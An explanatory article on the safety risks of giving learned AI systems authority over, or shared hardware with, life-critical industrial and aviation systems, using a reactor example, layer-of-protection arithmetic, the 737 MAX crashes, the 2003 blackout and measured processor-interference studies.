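# Giving an AI access to the hardware of a life-critical system: how failures spread and how isolation limits them

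## What does it mean for an AI to share hardware with a critical system?

A life-critical system is a machine or plant whose failure can kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a railway's signals or a chemical plant. Computers now run most of these systems, and engineers call those computers and the devices attached to them operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A fault in OT can move physical equipment, such as a valve, while a fault in an office computer usually loses data or wastes time.

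A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. In operational technology (OT), its owners can give it some authority over the physical process, or they can give it none but run it on a processor, network or power supply that the process also needs. Most of the worry is about authority, with good reason, but a learned system without any can still slow down the programs that control the process.

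### The control loop and the safety system

A typical OT system contains many control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures a physical property, and a controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the set point, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. According to NIST, a cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can be nested, so that a slow outer loop supplies the set point for a fast inner one. Operators watch the loops on screens, where they can also change set points and adjust the controller.

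A safety system is separate equipment whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and on most days it does not have to act. It is separate because it should keep working even if the ordinary controller fails. According to NIST, designers historically kept the safety system physically and logically apart from the rest of the control equipment, with no network connection between them. Some modern products add a connection so that the safety system can pass information to the controller.

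### A cooled reactor

Take a steel vessel in which chemicals react at 180 °C and give off heat. Cold water runs through a jacket around it. A temperature sensor reports to a controller, which opens and closes the cooling valve. The simplest rule the controller could follow is

u = 40 + 5 × (T − T_set)

where u is the valve opening in per cent, T the measured temperature and T_set the set point, both in °C. With the set point at 180 °C, the valve stands 40% open when the vessel is on target and 60% open at 184 °C. Real controllers add terms for how long an error has lasted and how fast it is changing, so that the loop settles on the set point and not merely near it.

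Three protections back up the loop. An alarm, which uses the same temperature sensor as the loop, sounds in the control room at 190 °C. At 195 °C an independent automatic trip, with its own sensor and valves, stops the feed of chemicals and opens an emergency water line. A spring-loaded relief valve with no electronics vents the vessel if the pressure gets too high. At about 200 °C a second, unwanted reaction begins. Reaction rates rise roughly exponentially with temperature, but the heat a cooling jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the water. Beyond some point, the vessel therefore heats itself faster than the water can cool it, which chemists call a runaway.

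The temperatures are illustrative, but the second reaction comes from a real accident. In December 2007, T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, was making its 175th batch when a 2,500-gallon reactor burst and killed four employees. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2009) concluded that the cooling had probably failed because of a blocked water pipe or a faulty valve. An unintended reaction then began above 390 °F (about 199 °C), only slightly hotter than normal production. The reactor exploded about ten minutes after the operators reported a cooling problem, which left them little time to work out what was wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, uses the same kind of failure, a heat-producing batch that loses its cooling, as its typical example of a runaway reaction.

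Backup layers may also be missing or inadequate. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a dye reactor with no temperature or pressure alarms and no automatic shutdown. Its chart recorder could record only up to 150 °C, although the dye began to decompose at 195 °C. H2Tools, a safety website, summarises CSB findings on what appears to be the T2 explosion, where the relief valve was too small for a runaway and the cooling had no backup. Processing Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board finds runaway reaction caused Louisville reactor explosion* reports that two workers died at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024, when pressure in a reactor exceeded what the emergency relief system could vent. The relief valve in the example can therefore serve as a last defence only if it is large enough for the worst case.

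### Five levels of access

What an AI could do to this reactor depends mostly on its write access, the ability to change a value, command, setting or program rather than just read it.

| Access | What the AI could do to the reactor | What still protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Record temperatures and predict when the cooling pump will wear out | Every layer, untouched |
| Advise a person | Recommend less cooling, or attribute a real temperature rise to a bad sensor | The operator's judgement, then alarm, trip and relief valve |
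| Change set points within limits | Move the target anywhere from 175 to 185 °C | The limits and the controller, then alarm, trip and relief valve |
| Drive actuators directly | Shut the cooling valve | Alarm, trip and relief valve |
| Change programs, calibration or safety settings | Rewrite the valve rule, make the sensor read low, raise the trip from 195 to 250 °C | The relief valve, if it is large enough |

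The order is based on how much the AI can write. Harm doesn't always increase in the same order, since bad advice that an operator follows can do more damage than a set point that stays within its limits.

Read access is mostly harmless if it really is read-only. The fullest official guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cyber-security agencies, and seven partner bodies. They encourage plants to push data out to the AI so that it never has a standing connection into the plant network. Otherwise, read-only access may depend only on a setting that can be changed.

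When an AI only gives advice, safety depends on the operator's judgment. CISA and ASD's ACSC worry that false alarms will distract operators, that operators will lose the skill of running the plant by hand, and that a language model will produce plausible but false information. They say such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). If an operator accepts every recommendation, the AI in effect controls the cooling valve, with a few seconds' delay.

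Limits on set points are useful only if a component other than the AI enforces them. If the controller rejects any target above 185 °C, the worst the AI can do by changing the set point is run the vessel hot and cut the margin before the trip from 15 degrees to 10. If the AI's own software runs the check, the fault that produces a bad target may also disable the check.

An AI that controls actuators directly bypasses the ordinary controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution here because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they advise plants to limit active AI control that has no human in the loop. But they also note that some programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that manage local control loops, already run lightweight pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

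The largest jump is to programs, calibration and safety settings, because here the AI can change the protections themselves. Suppose it recalibrates the temperature sensor to read 10 °C low. The controller then holds the reading at 180 °C while the vessel is at 190 °C. The alarm uses the same sensor, so when it sounds at a reading of 190 °C, the vessel is already at 200 °C and the second reaction has begun. This single change defeats both the controller and the alarm, which looked independent (engineers call this a common-cause failure). The trip still works because it has its own sensor and acts at a true 195 °C. But if the AI can also change the trip's threshold, the spring-loaded valve is the only protection left.

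NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and interference with safety systems, among the incidents that could endanger life, whoever or whatever causes them. An AI could have this level of access in practice, since CISA and ASD's ACSC expect equipment vendors to sell increasingly sophisticated devices with built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control".

### Sharing a computer without any authority

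Now suppose the AI only predicts pump wear. It has no permission to write to anything, but to save money the plant runs it on the same industrial computer as the cooling controller. When the AI loads a large batch of data, the controller may have to wait for memory, and a late valve command can be as bad as a wrong one. If they share a power supply, a single electrical fault stops both. If they share a network, the AI's traffic competes with the sensor readings. An invented planning example for a generator, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, requires the AI's data collection to stay below 80% of network bandwidth.

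Whether an AI can control a critical system is independent of whether it shares hardware with that system. An AI on a computer in another building can have full command of the cooling valve, while an AI with no command over anything can run on the same chip as the controller. A review of permissions would reveal only the first arrangement.

The motives differ as well. Operators grant authority because they hope for efficiency, lower costs and better decisions. The planning example sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the project is imaginary, so these figures are not evidence of what AI delivers. Operators also want speed. NIST points out that people may be unable to meet the timing that some processes demand, and that automatic controllers may be necessary. But this is an argument for automation in general, and the reactor's conventional controller is already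 fast. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job, and add that AI systems may be too slow for strict real-time control.

Shared hardware also saves space, weight, power, cost and cable. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (Benz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on chip design, describes this change in cars. A traditional car has hundreds of small dedicated computers, which manufacturers are now replacing with a few powerful ones. Engine, brake and cruise control can then run on the same chip as camera perception and entertainment, with shared memory and communication. Benz sees the same pressure in robotics and aerospace, and identifies a drawback: programs that contend for the same memory interfere with each other. Factories made a similar trade when they replaced separate wires to every sensor and actuator,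 which were expensive but kept faults apart, with a single shared network known as a fieldbus.

The usual remedies are isolation, least privilege and air gaps. Isolation is any arrangement that stops a fault or a command in one component from affecting another. Least privilege gives a component only the access its task requires. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. For the pump-wear predictor, least privilege means permission only to read pump data, and isolation means a separate computer, or at least a fixed share of the common one. An air gap would cut the plant network off from the internet, but it wouldn't stop two programs on the same machine from competing for memory.

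### Three kinds of learned system

AI systems can behave very differently from one another once installed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change.

A neural network frozen after training is the easier case because engineers can test the exact version that will run, and test each update before installing it. For example, they might train a small network on records of past batches and let it set the cooling valve. Its workings are still hard to inspect, though. In conventional design, as the FAA explains, an engineer can trace each low-level requirement back to a higher one. Engineers can't trace thousands of numerical weights this way, and existing software assurance methods don't fully cover them. Conditions can also arise that the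 training data never included, such as a new supplier's chemicals.

A controller that keeps learning in service has no fixed version to approve. After a winter of very cold cooling water, it may have adjusted to small valve openings, so the controller running in the first hot week of summer would differ from the one that passed the tests. Since nobody can approve every version in advance, assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification.

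The third kind is a language-model agent, a large language model trained to produce text and placed in software that lets it act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued jointly by six agencies from five countries, lists the parts as the model plus external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model's weights are often frozen, but that is a poor reason to put an agent in the FAA's easier class. The agent's behaviour also depends on the text that reaches it, the contents of its memory and usually some deliberate randomness, so the same weights can produce different actions on different days. Its tools determine its access to the plant. An agent with a tool that queries the temperature log has read access, and an agent with a tool that edits controller programs has the highest level of access in the table,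 whatever task its owners intended.

Practice already differs from official advice. In its notice announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) described agentic AI as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments". But under the guidance, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, organisations should use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. At the reactor, that might allow an agent to summarise the shift log, but it would rule out giving the agent access to the cooling valve.

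## How does one wrong output turn into a chain of failures?

The cooled reactor has a control loop, an alarm, a trip and a relief valve between a disturbance and an explosion. One wrong number can defeat several of these at once if they all use it. Suppose the plant installs a learned system that filters noise out of the temperature signal, and connects both the controller and the alarm to the filtered value instead of the raw sensor. The filter then freezes and keeps reporting 178 °C, two degrees below the set point.

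The controller acts on the wrong value and, under the simple rule, sets the valve to 40 + 5 × (178 − 180) = 30% open, which gives too little cooling. The filtered reading stays at 178 °C however hot the vessel gets, so the valve stays at 30%. With a working sensor, the reading would rise as the vessel warmed, and the controller would open the valve further.

Real controllers make this worse because they also respond to how long an error has lasted. If this one closes the valve by an extra percentage point per minute for each degree below target, a constant two-degree error closes it by two points a minute, and after 15 minutes the valve is shut and no cooling is left.

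The alarm should sound at 190 °C, but it also receives the 178 °C reading and stays silent. The operators see a steady temperature near the target and have no reason to look further. The trip uses a separate sensor, so it still stops the feed and opens the emergency water line.

Even a successful trip can cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose a second reactor draws its cooling water from the same pump. When the emergency line opens, pressure in the shared pipe falls, and the second reactor gets less water through the same valve opening. Its controller compensates by opening the valve wider, perhaps from 40% to 90%. This keeps the temperature on target but leaves almost no spare cooling, so a disturbance that the reactor would normally absorb can overheat it. Engineers call it a cascading failure when one component drops out, others take over its load or lose a shared supply, and some of them then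 fail too.

### How much protection is left

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a disturbance gets past every layer. They multiply the number of times the disturbance occurs per year by each layer's probability of failing when needed. This calculation is valid only if the layers fail independently.

The table applies the method to the reactor. All of its figures are illustrative, and none comes from data about an AI.

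| | Ordinary cooling upset | AI fault that also falsifies the alarm's reading | AI fault that falsifies the alarm's and the trip's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences per year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alarm response fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trip fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Accidents per year | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

An ordinary upset leads to an accident once in a million years. If an AI fault causes the upset and also falsifies the reading that the alarm and the trip both use, only the relief valve remains, and the rate rises to once in 10,000 years. The AI fault is ten times rarer than the ordinary upset, but each fault is 1,000 times more likely to lead to an accident because it disables both the alarm and the trip. The resulting accident rate is therefore 100 times higher.

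The middle column shows the value of the trip's separate sensor. With it, the AI fault only doubles the plant's existing risk. Without it, the AI fault would have to occur less than once in 10,000 years for the plant to return to one accident in a million years, and nobody could establish that by watching the AI run.

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, works through a similar case without any AI. A vessel can overfill with liquid hydrocarbon, burst and cause a fatal fire. The level controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The high-level alarm depends on that controller, and a second loop that could vent the pressure runs on the same control system, so neither counts as independent protection. That leaves a relief valve that fails 1 time in 100 and a 1-in-10 chance that someone is nearby, which gives 0.0001 deaths a year.

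An operator mistake during start-up can also overfill the vessel. Beedle estimates that this happens 0.2 times a year, twice as often as the controller failure. Although the operator is certain to be standing there, the mistake leads to only a fifth as many deaths, 0.00002 a year, because it leaves the alarm and the second loop working.

Engineers also have rules about what counts as a layer. In teaching slides from Purdue University, the operator counts only once, and only if there are about 20 minutes to respond to the alarm before the hazard develops. The operators at T2 Laboratories had about ten minutes, so an alarm there would not have counted as a layer.

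Beedle mainly argues that LOPA is often too pessimistic. At the standard rate of 0.1 dangerous failures per loop per year, a site with 200 control loops would have about 20 a year, which is more than plants generally report. Many failures are also slow drifts that operators notice in time. Beedle also thinks the second loop should get some credit. If the two loops use separate input and output cards, a fault is extremely unlikely to disable both and nothing else, while a failure of the whole control system would probably shut the plant down. Crediting the second loop lowers the reliability required of the trip by one standard grade.

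These are good arguments about hardware that breaks at random, but they are harder to apply to an AI with write access to both loops. The AI can reach both loops even when they run on separate cards. A wrong but plausible value also leaves the plant running, and operators can catch a slow drift only if they have another, correct reading. So the strict treatment of shared components probably suits an AI better than it suits the equipment Beedle describes. The frequency of the AI fault is the least well-supported number in the reactor table, because plants have decades of experience with control loops and very little with AI in this position.

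### Common-cause failure

Designers often protect against failure by installing two of a component. How much this helps depends on how often one cause disables both.

Industries define common-cause failure slightly differently, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The nuclear industry's definition requires that a shared cause directly leave two or more components in a failed state at about the same time. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, also requires that the whole system fail. If one cause disables two of three channels and the third prevents an accident, the event counts only under the nuclear definition, which makes that definition more useful for learning from near misses.

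The usual way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model. Let p be the probability that one channel fails when the plant needs it, and let β be the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared with the other channel. The probability that both fail is then

((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term is the chance that both channels fail separately, and the second is the chance that a shared cause disables both. With p = 0.01 and no shared causes, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.009² = 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, so the total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times higher.

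| Fraction of failures that are shared (β) | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.0100 |

Adding more copies helps little if the shared cause disables all of them. At β = 0.1, a third channel only reduces the probability from 0.00108 to 0.00100. To do much better, designers have to reduce β, for example by using a different type of sensor or a separate power supply.

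Frequent testing also helps less than one might expect. exida, a safety consultancy, gives a version of the formula for two channels that technicians test at regular intervals:

(λ_N × T)² / 3 + λ_C × T / 2

Here λ_N is the rate of independent dangerous failures, λ_C is the rate of shared ones, and T is the time between tests. Halving T divides the first term by four but the second only by two, because a shared failure disables both channels at once, as if there were only one.

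The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of β, and engineers can easily miss a shared part. exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems* gives the example of a controller and its standby that plug into the same circuit board in the same chassis. Calculations don't always include that board.

If two computers run the same trained network, a misleading input produces the same wrong output on both. For this kind of error, β is close to 1 and the pair is no safer than one computer, though the second computer still protects against a broken chip. Two networks with different designs and training data should do better, but they could still fail under the same unusual conditions if neither dataset included them. An engineer would have to measure how often the networks fail together rather than assume it is rare because the programs differ.

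### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a false sensor reading led software to push the nose down repeatedly.

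The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Its input was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls when this angle gets too large. During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS responded to a high angle by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

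On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor's reading differed from the right one's by about 21 degrees from take-off to the end of the recording. MCAS therefore received a high angle when the real angle was normal, and it pushed the nose down. Lowering the nose did not correct the reading, because the error was in the sensor, so MCAS pushed again. The reactor's frozen temperature reading shuts the cooling valve in the same way.

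The false value also reached several systems besides MCAS. The Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) has separate sections on how the failed reading affected the air data system, engines, automatic throttle, stall-warning computer, flight controls and flight director, which displays steering guidance to the pilots. Another section covers the system that sets how heavy the control column feels.

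In the reactor, the shared value silences the alarm, but on the Lion Air flight it set off too many. The pilots' control column shook, and they received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These symptoms were real, but they did not identify the cause. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed to it more directly, but that alert was not available on that aircraft.

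The pilots were supposed to be the remaining protection. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed US guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Boeing had rated the hazard only "Major", and the Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions behind this rating were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly. In LOPA terms, Boeing gave the pilots credit for a response that the same sensor fault made much harder.

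The day before the crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error. They stopped MCAS by switching off the electric stabiliser trim, which removed its access to the actuator, and landed safely. They did not include this step in their fault report. The flight manual and pilot training did not mention MCAS, so the next crew had little chance of finding the remedy themselves.

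Investigators disagree about parts of the Ethiopian accident. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack input. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, says a foreign object, most likely a bird, caused the false input, and objects that the Ethiopian report left out the NTSB's evidence. It also considers the report misleading about missing MCAS documentation, because Boeing had sent information to every operator four months before the accident. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticises the lack of attention to the crew's actions. Neither the NTSB nor Aviation Week disputes in these criticisms that MCAS acted on a false reading.

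MCAS was conventional software with fixed rules, so we can't use the crashes to estimate how often a learned system would produce a wrong output. But they are strong evidence of the danger of giving software authority over hardware, because a simple program with one input and control of one surface was enough to bring down two airliners. Better inspection of the program's logic alone would not have solved the problem, because the design relied on a single sensor. A learned controller in the same position would have the same weakness, and it could also give a wrong command when its sensors were working properly.

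### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's operators relied on software that alerted them when a line or generator changed state. Shortly after 14:14, this software stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. FirstEnergy had no alarm for alarm system failures, so the operators took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy.

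At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The backup would have protected FirstEnergy against a broken computer, but this fault was in the program. Charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid measurement. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms still did not work.

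While the alarms were down, the rest of the computer system generally kept collecting valid data and sending it to neighbouring companies. One of these, AEP, phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for the event and did not pursue it. The first sign that any of them had recognised the computer problem came at 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped.

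The alarm software that failed in 2003 did not control any power lines, but it caused damage because people relied on its output to decide when to act. They would rely in the same way on a learned system that filters or ranks alarms, so that system could do harm even with read-only access to the plant. The 2003 fault was an ordinary software failure, however, so it doesn't show how often a learned alarm filter would fail.

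While the operators were unaware, FirstEnergy lost its main lines one after another.

| Time | Line | Load when it disconnected, as a share of its emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Protective relay reacted to the overload |

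When a line disconnects, its power shifts to the remaining lines. Losing the Hanna–Juniper line raised the load on the Star–South Canton line from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. Heavily loaded lines heat up and sag closer to anything underneath, although the investigators attributed the first three failures to overgrown trees. After those three lines failed, power shifted to smaller lines, and sixteen of them eventually failed too.

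Sammis–Star was different because it had no short circuit. Its relay, a device that automatically disconnects a line to protect it, measured voltage divided by current. A short circuit makes this ratio very low, but so did the low voltage and extreme load that afternoon. The relay disconnected the line, as its designers intended for such a reading, and cut the last large route for power from the south. Many other relays then responded to overloads in the same way. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

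The relays protected individual lines and generators from damage, but together they spread the blackout. Plant designers should account for this when they add automatic protections around an AI, because a device that correctly protects its own equipment can still overload its neighbours. The blackout is also an argument for some kinds of automation. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to disconnect demand, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

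*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American grid reliability organisation NERC, attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that "the alarm processor failed". Plenty of evidence supports this view. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and its technicians knew about the server failures long before the control room did. The case is therefore poor evidence that a software fault alone can bring down a grid. But an AI in a real plant would also depend on maintenance, training and communication, and a safety calculation that assumes all three are good will underestimate the risk.

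The cascade stopped partly because the disturbance weakened with distance, and partly because denser, higher-voltage networks could absorb it. It also helped that the northeast separated from the rest of the eastern grid, which kept the failures from spreading further and left most areas to the south and west with power. But the northeast had been importing electricity, so after the separation it had too little generation to meet its own demand, and much of it lost power. Most of New England kept its power because it broke away as a smaller island in which supply and demand came back into balance.

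## What can go wrong when an AI only runs on the same processor?

The 2003 blackout spread because the remaining lines had to carry the power from each line that dropped out. Programs on one computer also depend on each other through the hardware they share. The pump-wear predictor can therefore delay or stop the cooling controller, even without write access.

### Missing a deadline

Suppose a control task starts every 10 ms and has to finish before the next start. It normally takes 6 ms, of which 4 ms is calculation and 2 ms is waiting for data from memory. If the AI's traffic makes memory four times slower, the calculation still takes 4 ms but the waiting takes 8 ms, so the task needs 12 ms and misses its deadline by 2 ms. Nobody has changed its program, its inputs or anyone's permissions. With these numbers, the task is late whenever memory is more than three times slower.

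How much this matters depends on the process. If the controller skips a cycle whenever the previous one overruns, it acts every 20 ms instead of every 10. That makes almost no difference to the reactor, whose temperature changes over minutes, but a robot arm moving at 2 metres per second travels an extra 2 cm before the next correction. Many controllers also have a watchdog, a timer that shuts the machine down if a cycle is late. Shutting down is usually safe for a robot arm, but not for an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air.

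Engineers therefore need to know a task's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take, which must fit within its deadline. If the task has a processor to itself, they can analyse or measure this time and add a margin. On a chip with several cores, which run programs in parallel, the time also depends on what the other cores are doing. Girbal, Jean and colleagues explain in *Deterministic Platform Software for Hard Real-Time Systems Using Multi-Core COTS* that if programs can use the chip without restriction, the number of test cases grows exponentially with the number of cores and shared resources. It is also hard to prove that a test produced the conflict the engineers wanted to examine. So aircraft designers restrict what programs can share, for example with fixed time slots, and the certification guidance AC 20-193 covers the interference that remains.

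### Interference channels

An interference channel is a property of shared hardware through which one program can disturb another.

| Shared hardware | How the AI can slow down the controller |
|---|---|
| Cache, a small, fast memory on the chip | The AI's data replaces the controller's, or its requests fill queues that all the cores use |
| Memory bus and main memory | The controller's requests wait behind the AI's |
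| IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory a device can reach | The AI's devices fill its short list of recent address look-ups, so the controller's devices wait for new ones |
| Graphics processor | Both programs need the same calculating units, or the same memory behind them |
| Power supply | The AI's load brings the chip to its power limit, and the chip lowers its clock speed |
| Cooling | The AI's load heats the chip, which slows down to protect itself |

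A hypervisor, the usual software for dividing up a computer, can give each program its own cores and region of memory, which stops the AI from overwriting the controller's data. But Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025) point out in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* that it can't fully guarantee timing, because the programs still share the underlying cache, bus and main memory.

### Why neural networks load the memory

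A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights and reads them each time it produces an output. If they don't fit in the cache, the processor has to fetch them from main memory every time. The calculations are mostly large multiplications that a graphics processor can do in parallel, so it uses the weights quickly and keeps fetching more. In large servers, the graphics processor often has its own memory, but on the small boards common in robots and other machines, it shares memory with the ordinary processor.

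How much memory bandwidth an AI uses depends heavily on the size of its network. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a flight-control network with 18 million weights, which reads at least 36.3 megabytes per decision. At 100 decisions a second, it would read 3.6 gigabytes a second, about 5% of the bandwidth of its small target board. *Ripple* (2026) covers a language model with 8 billion weights, which reads 16.4 gigabytes for each token (a word or part of a word). Its computer can nominally move 273 gigabytes a second, so the model couldn't produce more than about 16 tokens a second even if nothing else used the memory.

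A language model that writes continuously can use all the bandwidth it gets. Its load is also hard to plan for because it lasts as long as the answer does, while a small frozen network usually does the same amount of work for every input.

*Ripple* also includes a test that separates the effect of memory from that of the cache. A program on the ordinary processor could read about 150 gigabytes a second while the graphics processor worked on data that fitted in its own cache. When the graphics processor's data no longer fitted, the program's speed fell to about 85 gigabytes a second. Each memory request took longer, although the ordinary processor was no slower and its cache worked as well as before.

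Some control tasks would hardly be affected. In the same work, a control job moved only 2 megabytes of data, while a job that builds a navigation map moved about 1.1 gigabytes. An AI is therefore more likely to delay the map than the control calculation, but a delayed map would leave any controller that relies on it using old information.

### Measured slowdowns

Bechtel and Yun (2019) report some of the most extreme slowdowns in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*. On cheap boards, they ran benchmarks alongside programs that deliberately overloaded the memory, giving each program its own core. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a synthetic test program took up to 346 times as long as usual, and a computer-vision benchmark up to 81 times as long. Smaller benchmarks that mostly fitted in a core's private cache took up to 5.4 times as long.

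Giving each core its own part of the shared cache reduced the test program's failed cache look-ups from 20% to 0.3%, but the program was about as slow as before because the cores still shared the cache's internal queues. Limiting each core's memory traffic cut the slowdown of the vision benchmark from 81 times to 1.2 times. At that rate, the 6 ms task would take 7.2 ms and meet its deadline.

Unlike these hostile programs, an ordinary AI running inference (using a trained network) would mostly read weights. When Bechtel and Yun used programs that mainly read memory, the smaller benchmarks slowed by less than 8% and the vision benchmarks by no more than about 2.3 times. These results are probably a better guide to the effect of a well-behaved AI on such a board, but a slowdown of 2.3 times would still stretch the 6 ms task to almost 14 ms.

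The IOMMU is a less obvious channel because its purpose is to protect memory. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on a ZCU104 development board, where one device transferred small blocks of data while others competed for the IOMMU's list of recent look-ups. The competition made 16-byte transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. With the IOMMU switched off, the same traffic from the other devices added only about 5% on average, so most of the delay came from the IOMMU.

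But the delay was only about 100 nanoseconds per transfer, regardless of the transfer's size, and it made almost no difference to 4-kilobyte transfers. The 6 ms task has 4 ms to spare, so it would miss its deadline only after about 40,000 delayed transfers in one cycle. This channel is mainly a concern for very fast loops that exchange many small messages.

### Sharing a graphics processor

Interference is harder to control on a graphics processor, which usually gives engineers fewer ways to reserve resources. In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran an image-recognition network as a high-priority job alongside various background jobs. Under two existing methods for protecting the high-priority job, its 99th-percentile response time (the time within which 99 out of 100 requests finish) rose to as much as 3.4 times normal. On one graphics card, a calculation took 1.02 to 2.15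 times as long when another program was running, even though the two used separate calculating units, because they still shared cache and memory.

The paper's scheduler predicts how much a background job will slow down the important one, and holds the background job back if the delay would be too long. This kept the 99th-percentile response time below the target or very close to it. That is a good result for an online service, but if a control task that runs every 10 ms met only 99% of its deadlines, it would still be late about once a second.

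Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared several ways of dividing a graphics processor. They ran one neural network at the fastest rate it could sustain alone, then counted late results as they increased the load from a second copy. On an NVIDIA A100, a large server processor, the best method split both the calculating units and the memory. With this method, almost no results were late for a medium-sized network, though a few were for the largest ones.

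The small Jetson Orin Nano board can split only the calculating units between networks, and its power limit made the isolation poor. With both networks running, the board approached its 20-watt limit and cut the graphics processor's clock speed to about half, which slowed both networks. Checking only that each network had its own calculating units would not have revealed this problem. When Martín and colleagues repeated the test on a related board with a 50-watt limit, the isolation was nearly ideal.

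Overheating can cut the clock speed in the same way. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports no slowdown from heat during tests on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. But a plant might run the same board in a closed cabinet in summer, so engineers would have to test it in those conditions with the AI running at full load.

### A robot arm with and without isolation

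The best evidence against alarm about sharing a processor comes from *Jiao*, in which Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the timing of a six-joint industrial robot arm. Its controller ran 1,000 times a second while perception software ran on the same chip. The researchers then replayed the same workload with the two separated by a hypervisor, which gave the controller its own cores, memory and devices.

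| | Without isolation | With isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of cycle time | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Largest deviation | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Deviations over 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |
| Missed cycles | 0 | 0 |

Isolation made the timing much steadier, but the controller didn't miss a cycle even without it. An AI on the same chip doesn't automatically make a machine unsafe, and a control loop with enough spare time can tolerate a good deal of interference.

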